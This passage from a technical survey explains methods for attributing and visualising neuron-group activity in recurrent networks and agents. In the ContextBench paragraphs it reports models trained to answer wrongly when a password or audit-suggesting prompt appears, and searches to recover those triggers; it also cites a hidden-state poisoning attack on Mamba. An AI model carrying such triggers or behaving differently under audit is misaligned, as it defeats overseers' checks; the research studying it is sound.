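Saturation defeats an ordinary gradient because it describes only the flat part of the curve. Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $x'$, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and average the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

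Here $q$ is the activation under study and $R_i$ is the attribution to input value $i$. The attributions add up to $q(x) - q(x')$, a property called completeness. In the saturation example, the line passes through the region where $\tanh$ is still climbing, and each input gets half of the final value.

An input's measured contribution depends on the baseline. A at step 1 contributes 0.70 to neuron 2 when compared with a blank, but only 0.45 when compared with B, because B would have left 0.25. In a text network the usual baseline is a vector of zeros, and neither it nor the points along the line correspond to words. The maps can also be too broad. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which integrated gradients marked needlessly large stretches of a series as important, though the comparison is meant to promote a rival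 method.

### Relevance propagation and contextual decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids gradients. It starts with the neuron's value and passes it backwards, layer by layer, as "relevance". Where a neuron $k$ computes a weighted sum, each earlier neuron $j$ gets a share in proportion to what it added:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + \epsilon}\; R_k$$

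where $a_j$ is the earlier neuron's activation, $w_{jk}$ is the weight, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, with the same sign as the sum, that keeps the denominator away from zero. It matters when contributions cancel. If two neurons add 3.0 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and without $\epsilon$ their shares would be 30 and −29 times the relevance.

Gates need a separate rule. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, recommend giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information and are not supposed to carry it. With the gates held fixed, the cell state divides exactly:

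$$c_3 = i_3 \tilde{c}_3 + f_3\, i_2 \tilde{c}_2 + f_3 f_2\, i_1 \tilde{c}_1$$

If the network writes 0.6 at step 1 and the next two forget gates are 0.9 and 0.5, then step 1 contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27 to the final value. Each forget gate below 1 therefore reduces the relevance of earlier steps, just as it reduces gradients. The candidate value $\tilde{c}$ also depends on the previous hidden state, so part of each step's contribution comes from earlier inputs.

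Arras and colleagues give an example in which the rule fails. An agent in a one-dimensional world can collect coins, but they count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward from a record of the episode. The network stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Because the rule assigns no relevance to gates, it credited only the coins. Splitting the relevance between gate and signal, either equally or in proportion to their values, gave the moneybag some of the credit.

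Contextual decomposition works forwards from a word or phrase that the researcher picks. It splits every state into a part that comes from the phrase and a part that comes from everything else, approximating the nonlinear functions so that they act on the two parts separately. The phrase's part at the last step is its contribution. The method suits questions about phrases such as "not good", but it needs a separate run for each word or phrase, and it depends on an accurate approximation.

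### Removing or replacing inputs

The most direct method is occlusion, which replaces one input, runs the network again and records how much the activation falls. It needs no access to the network's internals beyond the activation.

Replacing an input can give a different result from deleting it. In the sequence A, blank, B, replacing the blank with another blank changes nothing, but deleting it leaves A, B, and neuron 2 ends at 1.50 instead of 1.70. The blank contributed nothing itself, but it gave A an extra step to affect neuron 2. When timing matters, replacement is usually better because it keeps every other input in its place.

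The replacement can also create a sequence unlike any in the training data, and the network's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Replacing a word with several plausible alternatives and averaging the results reduces this problem.

Here is how these methods divide the two examples from earlier, where the correct totals are 0.40 and about 1.00:

| Method | Gate | Signal | Each saturating input | Runs needed for $T$ inputs |
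|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.003 | One forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | One forward and one backward per point on the line |
| Relevance propagation, none to gates | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | One forward, one backward |
| Setting to zero | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | One forward, plus one per input |

### Tests with known answers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) tested these methods on arithmetic. Each sequence contained random numbers, two of them marked by their position in the input vector. An LSTM with a single memory cell had to add the two marked numbers or subtract the second from the first. The researchers trained 50 networks per task, all of which had very small errors, and checked whether the attributions followed the numbers' values.

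On addition, gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and relevance propagation with none to gates were all nearly perfect. Subtraction separated them. A correct method should have a correlation of 100% with the first number and −100% with the second, and all its attribution should go to those two steps:

| Method | First number | Second number | Share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
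| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Relevance propagation, none to gates | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Relevance propagation, half to gates | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

Subtraction requires the network to track which number came first, but addition doesn't. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because the networks had always received two marked numbers and handled a missing one badly. They attribute the failure of contextual decomposition to saturated gates.

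Their other test used an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes. From 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, they took those the network had classified correctly. They then deleted up to three words from each, starting with the most relevant, and measured the fall in accuracy. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and the best form of occlusion scores 100, relevance propagation scored 97 when it gave no relevance to the gates and −3 when it split relevance equally with them. Contextual decomposition scored 92 and gradient × input scored 66.

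The test favours occlusion because both work by removing words. Contextual decomposition had no such advantage, yet it did well here after failing at subtraction. Perhaps sentiment is closer to addition, with each word raising or lowering the total. If so, a method that works on reviews could still fail on a group of neurons that tracks order.

Relevance propagation that assigns no relevance to gates did well in both tests, and *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats gates the same way. It is a sensible first choice for an LSTM, but I would not rely on it alone when an input may have its effect through a gate, as with the moneybag. Arras and colleagues also report in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that the method's arithmetic results got worse with more memory cells, possibly because the larger networks stored numbers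 in their gates.

### Benchmarks on time series

The results are worse when each step has many features. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets, mostly with 50 features over 50 steps, with informative values in known positions. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, which excluded networks that never learned the task. They replaced the values that each method ranked highest with fresh noise from the original distribution, so the altered sequences still resembled the training data.

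For the LSTM, this lowered accuracy no more clearly than replacing values at random. In all the networks, the methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features within them. They often marked every feature at an important step. This is a smaller problem for a text network, where the usual question is which word mattered, than for a network that reads 50 sensors at once.

The benchmark's proposed remedy is temporal saliency rescaling, which blanks out one time step at a time, recomputes the whole attribution map and measures how much the map changes. For the steps with the largest changes, it repeats this with each feature, then multiplies the time-step and feature scores. With plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These gains are modest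 for so much extra computation, and they were not measured on an LSTM.

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't solved the problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) found that RISE and LIME did best on time series, but that no method came close to the true distribution of importance. RISE averages the network's output over many random masks, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input.

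Researchers also disagree about how to score the methods. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared scores based on altering the input with scores based on known answers. Explanations for one class often scored better on the first measure, while those for the other class scored better on the second. The comparison used simple series with a single feature, but the result is worrying because real data has no known answers to check against.

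*TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the top-ranked time points and retrains four kinds of network on them. Retraining avoids testing a network on sequences with missing points, which it never saw in training. However, it measures whether the chosen points contain enough information for the task, and the original network may have used different points. For someone studying a particular network, it is more useful to first try the method on a similar network, trained on a task where the important time points are already known. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package for creating data for such tasks.

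### Influence through particular gates and neurons

An attribution to inputs leaves out the route by which an input had its effect. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, divide the influence further, among routes through the network. By the chain rule, the gradient from an input to an output is a sum over all the paths between them:

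$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\; \prod_{\text{steps } n \to n' \text{ on the path}} \frac{\partial n'}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are neighbouring gates or states. Averaging this over points between a baseline and the real input, as in integrated gradients, gives each path its own attribution.

One study examined how a two-layer LSTM language model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the boys behind the tree run". The quantity $q$ was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. The baseline replaced the subject's vector with the midpoint between its singular and plural vectors. This isolates grammatical number, whereas a baseline of zeros would have removed the whole word.

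The same path had the largest positive attribution in every type of sentence. It ran through the first layer's candidate value into its cell, up to the second layer's candidate value, and then along the second layer's cell state until the verb. Two of the 650 neurons stood out in that last part, the same two that an earlier study had found by ablation.

The main path's share was still fairly small. With a phrase such as "behind the tree" in between, it had 5 to 10% of the positive attribution among 6,946 paths. In longer sentences, it had 3 to 7% among 41,561 paths. Lu and colleagues call the other paths' overall contribution insignificant by comparison, which is hard to reconcile with those shares.

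Their intervention is better evidence. In the sentences with one such phrase, the full model chose the right verb form 87% of the time. Keeping only the subject's main path, and setting the other gates and candidate values to their averages, lowered accuracy to 70%. Removing only that path lowered it to 51%, about the same as guessing, while removing the corresponding path from the other noun ("tree") instead raised it to 93%. So the model needs the subject's path, but that path alone accounts for only part of its accuracy. The number of paths grows exponentially with sentence length, so the method suits short stretches of text.

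### Attributing a whole group's pattern

All these methods divide a single number, so a group first needs one number to represent it. For a group defined as a direction, that number is $w^\top h_t$, and each input's contribution to it is the weighted sum of its contributions to the neurons. For groups defined by a threshold, it helps to begin with the full table. For A, blank, B it is:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
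|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| blank | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.81 | 1.70 |

As in the search for the most active windows, the lowest value in the group is the right measure for this pattern. Here that value is neuron 1's 0.81, which came entirely from A. Gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero therefore both assign B a contribution of zero, even though without B, neuron 2 would end at 0.70 and the pattern would no longer occur.

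Both inputs are necessary, because replacing either one with a blank breaks the pattern. Replacing A lowers the group's minimum from 0.81 to 0, and replacing B lowers it to 0.70. The Shapley value is a natural way to divide credit for the pattern itself. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one changes. Here, whichever input is added second completes the pattern, so A and B each get half the credit.

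The number of orders grows very quickly, so for longer sequences researchers average over a random sample of them. Comparing the sequence with a similar one that lacks the pattern takes less computation. For example, comparing A, blank, B with A, blank, blank isolates what B added. If the pattern has to last several steps, researchers can divide the lowest value of any neuron at any of those steps among the inputs.

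*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) gives relevance rules for an LSTM that assign a share of the output to every complete route through the network. One can use these shares to compute how much of the output passes through any group of neurons, which is separate from how the inputs activated the group.

### Recurrent layers in current models

The matrix states of newer language models are easier to divide than an LSTM's. If $A_t$ stands for the combined shrinking and erasing in Gated DeltaNet-2, for example, its update is $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + k_t z_t^\top$. Substituting as before, with a starting state of zero, gives

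$$S_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\big)\, k_s z_s^\top$$

so the contribution of each write to the state is exact. The layer reads the state by taking a weighted sum of its rows, so what it reads divides in the same way.

As with the input-switched network, this method doesn't count a token's erasure of old content as a contribution. It also applies to only one layer. The layer's keys and writes come from its inputs, which in a deep model already combine information from many earlier tokens. Tracing a state back to the original text therefore still requires a method that can handle the nonlinear parts of the model.

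MambaLRP adapts relevance propagation to Mamba layers. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) applied it to the image model Vision Mamba and compared the resulting maps with recordings of where people looked. The maps agreed strongly with people's gaze on medical images. On natural images, the two could cover nearly the same regions while their intensities within those regions were almost uncorrelated. People and networks may classify the same picture using different features, so this comparison can't establish whether MambaLRP identifies what the network used.

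## Generating new sequences that produce the pattern

Activation maximisation, which is feature visualisation extended over time, constructs a new sequence that makes a chosen neuron or group as active as possible. Searching a recording can only return sequences that somebody collected, and if two inputs always occur together in the recording, the search can't show which of them the group responds to. Constructing a sequence avoids this problem. The main risk is that the result may be a sequence the network would never receive.

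### The objective for a group

For a group at step $t$, the search looks for

$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_t} \; q(h_t) - \lambda\, R(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $q$ turns the group's values into one number, $R$ measures how unrealistic the sequence is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The researcher fixes the starting state, the number of steps and the step at which to measure. The search then takes small gradient steps, as it does for images, but adjusts every input in the sequence at once.

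Some restriction on the inputs is essential. In the two-neuron network, doubling every input doubles the activity, so a search over arbitrary vectors would never finish. Suppose it may use only A, B and blank, over three steps:

| Sequence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A,A,A | 2.71 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 1.20 |
| A,A,B | 1.71 | 2.20 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| A,blank,B | 0.81 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 0.81 |

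The sum peaks at 3.91 for both A,A,A and A,A,B. A search that returned only A,A,A would suggest that B is irrelevant, and one that returned only A,A,B would suggest that the sequence must end in B. Neither result would show that a single A can be enough, as in A,blank,B.

Maximising the lower value, the score already used for ranking recorded windows, breaks the tie. Its gradient only involves whichever neuron is lowest at the moment, which can make the search jump back and forth. A soft minimum is smoother:

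$$q(h_t) = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} h_{t,j}\, e^{-\beta h_{t,j}}}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{-\beta h_{t,j}}}$$

It is an average that gives most of the weight to the neurons with the lowest values. With $\beta = 5$, A,A,B scores 1.75, close to its true minimum of 1.71. If the pattern has to last several steps, the sums can also run over those steps.

However, the strongest sequence still isn't typical. To find out what the pattern requires, it is better to stop rewarding activity above 0.8 and penalise every non-blank input. Over three steps, four sequences then tie for first place, each with two non-blank inputs: A,A,blank; A,B,blank; A,blank,B; and blank,A,B. A single run would return only one of them, so the researcher should repeat the search from different starting points, preferably penalising sequences that resemble earlier answers.

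### Searching over words

Words can't be changed in small gradient steps. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried several ways around this on a recurrent model trained on 566,435 image captions. The model had two GRUs of 1,024 neurons each, one predicting the next word and the other predicting visual features of the image.

Optimising the word vectors directly worked badly. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, so replacing them with real words changed the input a great deal. The better approach gives each position a probability for every word in the vocabulary and feeds the network the corresponding mixture of word vectors. The search adjusts the probabilities and gradually forces each mixture towards a single word:

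$$p_t = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t + g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\pi_t$ holds the current probabilities at position $t$, $g_t$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature that the search slowly lowers. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at $\tau = 1$ but become about 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$. The noise makes the search try different words, each in proportion to its current probability.

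The temperature matters because a mixture of inputs can activate the neurons more strongly than any real input. In the two-neuron network, A,A followed by a mixture of about a quarter A and three quarters B brings both neurons to about 1.96, while no permitted three-step sequence brings both above 1.71.

A single hidden neuron in a GRU reaches its maximum easily, so Poerner and colleagues clustered neurons with correlated activity and maximised each group's average activation. The Gumbel method produced significantly higher activations than the best five-word phrases from the captions, both for groups in the two GRUs and for single neurons in the output layers.

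Some of the generated phrases were informative, though they were not sentences. For the output neuron that predicts "race", the best caption phrase, "finish line at a horse", scored 9.45, while the generated phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles [sic] enthusiast they", scored 13.32. The generated phrase shows that motorcycle racing also activates the neuron. In the visual network, the best caption phrases contained words such as "a" and "and", but the generated ones rarely did, so those words had probably appeared only because they are common in captions.

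### Swapping tokens and keeping the text fluent

Current methods for language models mostly keep real tokens throughout. Greedy Coordinate Gradient starts from a random prompt, uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help, and runs the most promising candidates through the model to find which works best.

The second step is necessary because the gradient can be wrong about a complete swap. For example, suppose the input to the two-neuron network is A,A,A and the objective is the lower of the two neurons' values. Neuron 2 is lower, at 1.20, and the gradient predicts that replacing the last A with B will raise the score to 2.20. The real score is 1.71, because the swap also lowers neuron 1 by 1, making it the lower of the two.

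Beam search builds the sequence from left to right without using gradients, keeping several of the best partial sequences at each step. This suits recurrent networks because the search only needs to store the hidden state of each partial sequence and apply one update per new token. Keeping just one partial sequence is risky. For example, if the objective is the sum, A and B tie after the first step, and a search that keeps only B can never score above 2.65.

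Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, combine both approaches. They start with several independent beam searches, then improve the results with token swaps, reserving places for each group of prompts so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. They found that the starting prompt strongly affected whether a search succeeded. Only appending tokens is also a problem when the measurement is taken at the last token, because each addition moves the point of measurement. If a feature responds to only one word, the search may just repeat that word, so the method can also insert tokens in the middle. They report that it consistently beat earlier methods on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B.

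To keep the text readable, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) adds a fluency term:

$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_n} \; f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where $f$ is the activation and $p_i$ is the probability that the language model gives to token $i$ after the preceding ones. The method keeps the best prompt for each of several values of $\lambda$, so the researcher can see how much activation each gain in fluency costs. Very predictable text is not always good text, since endless repetition is predictable too.

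*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 205 features from Gemma and Llama models, counting only outputs within a range of fluency typical of human text. EPO's outputs activated 95% of the features more strongly than the strongest examples from a training corpus did. For one feature, the corpus examples mostly named recent celebrities, but EPO produced text that named famous people from the past and activated the feature more strongly, so a description based only on the corpus examples would have been too narrow.

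The same benchmark shows where token-by-token search fails. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a password appeared, then searched for inputs that produced those answers. EPO recovered one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and never recovered a two- or three-token password, because part of a password has no effect that the search could build on. Scoring a neuron group only as "has the pattern" or "doesn't" would cause the same difficulty, which is a good reason to use a graded score.

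Searching for prompts that produce a chosen internal activation can help a lot. Graham and colleagues studied a model that gave wrong answers when its prompt suggested an audit. Searching for such prompts using only the model's answers failed. They then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger inside the model and searched for prompts that maximised activation along the probe's direction. These prompts produced the behaviour nearly 100% of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a researcher looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

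An optimised prompt, even a fluent one, may activate a group through unusual internal states. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that optimised prompts contain rare tokens, and that simple classifiers could distinguish their internal activations from those of natural prompts, even when the model's outputs were similar. A useful check in a recurrent network is to measure the distance from the final hidden state to the nearest recorded one. If that distance is large, the sequence shows what can activate the group but gives little evidence of what normally does.

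The language models in these recent tests are transformers, which rely on attention instead of a recurrent state. No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to optimise token sequences to explain neurons in a recurrent language model. The nearest work is about security. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that certain short inputs can make Mamba models lose information they had stored. Most of the token-swapping methods should in principle work on recurrent models, since they need only gradients and repeated runs, but nobody seems to have measured how well.

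### Generating single states for an agent

Agents that act on images have continuous inputs, but realism is harder to enforce. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) first tried ordinary activation maximisation on agents that play Atari games. The generated images looked nothing like the games, even with the usual penalties for noisy images.

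They therefore trained a generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play. The generator is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the frame from that vector. Training keeps the latent vectors close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so a random vector from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible frame. The search then adjusts the latent vector instead of the pixels, and the decoder produces the frame.

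A standard autoencoder tends to leave out small objects, such as the ball in Pong, which is only a few pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent, and also penalised reconstructions that changed the agent's outputs. They then tested the agent by showing it only reconstructed frames as it played. In Pong, it scored −8 with a standard autoencoder and 14 with theirs, the same as with the real frames. In Q\*bert, it scored 31 with their autoencoder and 64 with the real frames, so some generators still lost details that mattered.

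The targets were based on the agent's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. One target was high for states in which even the best action had a low value, and another for states with a large gap between the best and worst actions. In Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, maximising the value of almost any action often produced a state with little oxygen left. The only sensible action in such a state is to surface, so the agent had apparently not learned what the oxygen meter was for. When the researchers watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation.

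They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. The generated low-value states contained cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with people. The researchers suspected that the agent didn't recognise the danger, and it did run people over in a second simulator with distracted pedestrians. The second test was necessary because the generator may have been unable to generate such collisions, which were presumably rare in the driving it had learned from.

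Each search produced a single state, which was one frame in Atari and a short stack of four or eight frames in the driving experiments. A single state is enough to test what an agent would do in a given situation, but it can't show how a recurrent agent reached its hidden state or how its actions led to what it now sees.

### A simulator that contains the agent

*Saliency as causality*, the unfinished draft mentioned at the start, extends the generator to whole sequences. The agent in the draft plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The player has to reach a coin at the far end of each level without touching buzzsaws or falling into chasms.

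The draft lists no authors, but it is very probably by Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick. A project summary by AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI safety research, lists them as the team and describes the same method applied to the same game. They are also named on the slides by Chiswick and colleagues.

The generator is again a variational autoencoder, but its decoder contains two networks that take turns. One is the agent, with its weights frozen. The other is a simulator of the game, an LSTM with 1,024 neurons followed by a small network that draws the frames. In simplified form, each step is

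$$o_t = g(s_t), \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

1. The simulator draws a frame $o_t$ from its own state $s_t$.
2. The agent receives the frame and updates its hidden state $h_t$.
3. The agent chooses an action $a_t$.
4. The simulator uses the action to compute its next state.

The latent vector determines how the sequence starts, and the loop produces the rest. Training changes only the simulator. After training, the search keeps both networks fixed and adjusts the latent vector to maximize the activity of the target neuron or group at the chosen step.

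Gradients can now travel from a neuron back through the frame it responded to, the simulator, the action that changed the game, and the earlier hidden state that led to the action. In the earlier example, where A made neuron 1 open a door and so caused input B, a simulator that had learned how the door works could pass part of B's credit back to A. This would work best when neuron 1 was near the value that opens the door, because elsewhere a small change in neuron 1 doesn't affect the door.

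To check whether the simulator had merely memorised how this agent plays, the researchers replaced the agent with an untrained one, and then with a fixed rule that always jumped right. They found that the game's behaviour was still roughly realistic. The check is sensible, but the figure meant to show this result is missing.

Chiswick and colleagues used the method to generate sequences in which the agent's estimate of future reward was high or low, or rose or fell between the first half and the second. They also optimised for particular series of actions, and for the activity of one hidden neuron.

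### Directions, buzzsaws and boxes

*Saliency as causality* reports that sequences that maximised single hidden neurons were mostly hard to interpret. The likely reason, according to the AI Safety Camp summary, is that each neuron encoded several features in different contexts. The researchers then maximised directions found by component analysis and thought the resulting sequences looked more meaningful.

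The draft doesn't give enough information to judge that. The sentence that should name the features has "XYZ" in their place. The text also introduces the directions as principal components but later calls them "ICs", which usually stands for independent components, and the two can be quite different. According to the camp summary, the team was still working on optimising directions and expected this to help.

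To test whether a direction meant what they thought, the researchers changed the hidden state while the agent played. Whenever it moved in the direction they associated with buzzsaws, they moved it in the direction for boxes instead. If $u_s$ and $u_b$ are the two directions, each of length 1, one way to write this is

$$\Delta h' = \Delta h - (u_s^\top \Delta h)\, u_s + (u_s^\top \Delta h)\, u_b$$

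where $\Delta h$ is the original change in the hidden state. A movement of 0.6 towards "buzzsaw" becomes a movement of 0.6 towards "box", and if the two directions are at right angles, the rest of the change stays as it was. Boxes are safe to land on and buzzsaws are fatal, so an agent that mistook one for the other should jump onto buzzsaws more often. The draft reports that it did so "much more often".

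This claim has no statistics behind it, only a "TODO" note proposing a bar chart of deaths with and without the swap. There is also no comparison with random directions, which matters because almost any large disturbance could make an agent clumsier and kill it more often. Buzzsaw deaths are better evidence if deaths from other causes stay the same.

The second swap is confusing too. The researchers replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm, and the agent fell into chasms more often. They explain that the agent expected to land on an island, but that expectation would follow from the opposite replacement or from exchanging the two directions. For now, the swap is best treated as a good experimental design.

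The draft lists several other limits. The researchers had to turn off the game's background images to simplify simulation. Generated sequences sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin. CaveFlyer, a game with richer dynamics, seemed too complex for a simulator of this size, though the researchers didn't finish training one. The generated sequences include only the agent's most likely action at each step, which leaves out rarer behaviour that may be important. The method also requires the whole agent to be differentiable.

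A search for maximum activity may also exploit the simulator's mistakes, just as a search over pixels exploits the agent's. If a generated sequence suggests that a group responds to buzzsaws, the researcher should check whether the group is also active in real episodes with buzzsaws.

Some newer agents, such as DreamerV3, learn a model of their environment during training. The draft suggests that a separate simulator might then only have to correct that model's errors. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* found that a small part of the agent's network was enough to control goal-directed behaviour, but says that how recurrent agents encode and use memory is still an open question.

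### Turning a hidden state back into a picture

One can also start from a hidden state and produce a picture of the environment it represents. Wichers, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024) on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine how a grid of live and dead cells changes at every step. They trained a recurrent network to predict a later grid, such as the fourth, from the first. For the fourth grid, an encoder turned the first grid into a hidden state, the recurrent layer updated that state three times, and a decoder turned the result into the predicted grid.

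The network never had to output the second or third grid. After training, the researchers applied the decoder to the intermediate hidden states to see whether those grids appeared anyway. To encourage this, they had trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first grid without recurrent steps in between, so that both would use the same format. In some runs, they then trained the decoder further to make its outputs hard to distinguish from real grids.

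A decoded picture counts as a match if at least 95% of its cells agree with one of the true intermediate grids. The first picture to match a given grid earns 1 point, and any later picture that matches the same grid earns half a point. The score is

$$\frac{\text{total points}}{\min(n,\, m-2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of intermediate hidden states and $m$ is the number of grids, including the first and last. With two of each in between, one match gives 0.5, and two pictures that both match the same grid give 0.75.

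| Steps | Trained to reproduce the first grid | Same weights at every step | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 20 | 0.40 |

These averages include only networks with 99% accuracy on the final grid, and use the better of the scores with and without the extra decoder training. The averages in the first three rows are impressive. The networks also learned the intermediate grids before the final one, which fits the idea that they worked through the game step by step.

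The fourth row is more relevant to someone studying an existing network, which probably wasn't trained to reproduce its input. Without that training, extra work on the decoder didn't help either, with an average score over ten runs of 0.44 before and 0.43 after. When the game and the network took different numbers of steps, the scores were around 0.73, even though the maximum in one of those set-ups was 1.5.

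The matching rule could also be too loose, because an empty grid counts as a match if fewer than 5% of the cells are alive. A score for empty grids would have been a useful comparison. Wichers and colleagues chose the game because the correct intermediate grids are known. Their attempt to use the method on a larger network trained on chess failed.

Where the decoder works, it could help explain a neuron group. A researcher could decode the same hidden state twice, once unchanged and once with the group set to its average activity, and see which part of the picture changes.

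## Following the hidden state's path and resting points

Searching a recording or generating new inputs can produce hundreds of different sequences that end in the same activation pattern, but doesn't explain why they do. To find out, researchers can treat the hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Each input moves the point, so a sequence traces a path, called a trajectory. The group's pattern is a region of this space, and the sequences that produce it are those whose paths end there. In the two-neuron network, the region is the corner where both values are at least 0.8.

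### Drawing one path per sequence

A layer of 100 neurons needs 100 dimensions, so a plot has to squeeze the states into two or three. Munz, Garcia and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, did this for an LSTM with 100 neurons that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Their procedure is simple:

1. Record the hidden state after every word of every review.
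2. Project all the states together, so that every review shares the same axes.
3. Colour each point by the prediction the network would make if the review ended there.
4. Join the points of a chosen review in order.

For a group of neurons, it makes more sense to colour each point by the group's lowest value, so that the region with the pattern stands out.

The tool also prints a word beside the path if that word moves the state further than a threshold set by the user. It measures each jump as $\|h_t - h_{t-1}\|$ in the original 100 dimensions. In one positive review, the marked words included "wonderfully", "strong" and "fascinating". In another, the prediction became highly positive at an actress's name, although nothing before it was favourable. The network had apparently learned to associate some names with good films, which its overall accuracy of 85% would not show.

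Like the step-by-step changes in a single neuron, these jumps include decay and the delayed effects of earlier inputs. For A, blank, B in the two-neuron network, the jump sizes are 1.00, 0.51 and 1.20. A better measure is the distance between where the input takes the state and where a blank would have taken it from the same place. For the same sequence, these distances are 1, 0 and 1.

Plots with many paths soon become unreadable, so *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) bundles similar paths from game-playing agents and highlights where episodes diverge.

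### What a projection can distort

Any projection loses information. If a plot of the two-neuron network showed only neuron 2, the sequences A,B and B,B would end at the same point, 1.5, although only A,B contains the pattern. PCA chooses directions better, by keeping those along which the hidden state varies most, but it can still omit a direction that matters only for a few words after "not".

Munz and colleagues used t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. The method shows clusters well but makes long distances unreliable. In one of their plots, a line that looks like a large jump represents a smaller distance than another line in the same path, so the tool needs a separate histogram of the true distances. Anything interesting in the plot is worth confirming with a measurement in the full hidden-state space.

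*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) adds training time as a further dimension. Each point in an MM-PHATE plot is one neuron at one time step in one epoch (a pass through the training data), so the plot doesn't show the path of the whole hidden state. The method links each neuron to others that respond similarly at the same moment, and to itself at other steps and epochs, then places linked points close together. This could show when during training a group of neurons formed.

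In an LSTM with 20 neurons, trained on recordings from monkeys' brains, MM-PHATE preserved 62% of each neuron's five nearest neighbours at a given step, compared with 44% for t-SNE, the next best method. However, MM-PHATE standardises each neuron's responses across inputs, so a group whose responses only grew stronger during training would appear unchanged. It also compares every point with every other. With 600 steps and 200 epochs, even this small network would give 2.4 million points, so Xie and colleagues plot a subset.

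### Finding the fixed points

A path is easier to interpret if one knows where the state would go if nothing new arrived. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, describe the standard way to find such points, which works with any differentiable recurrent network:

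1. Choose an input $x$ and hold it constant. For text, this is usually a vector of zeros.
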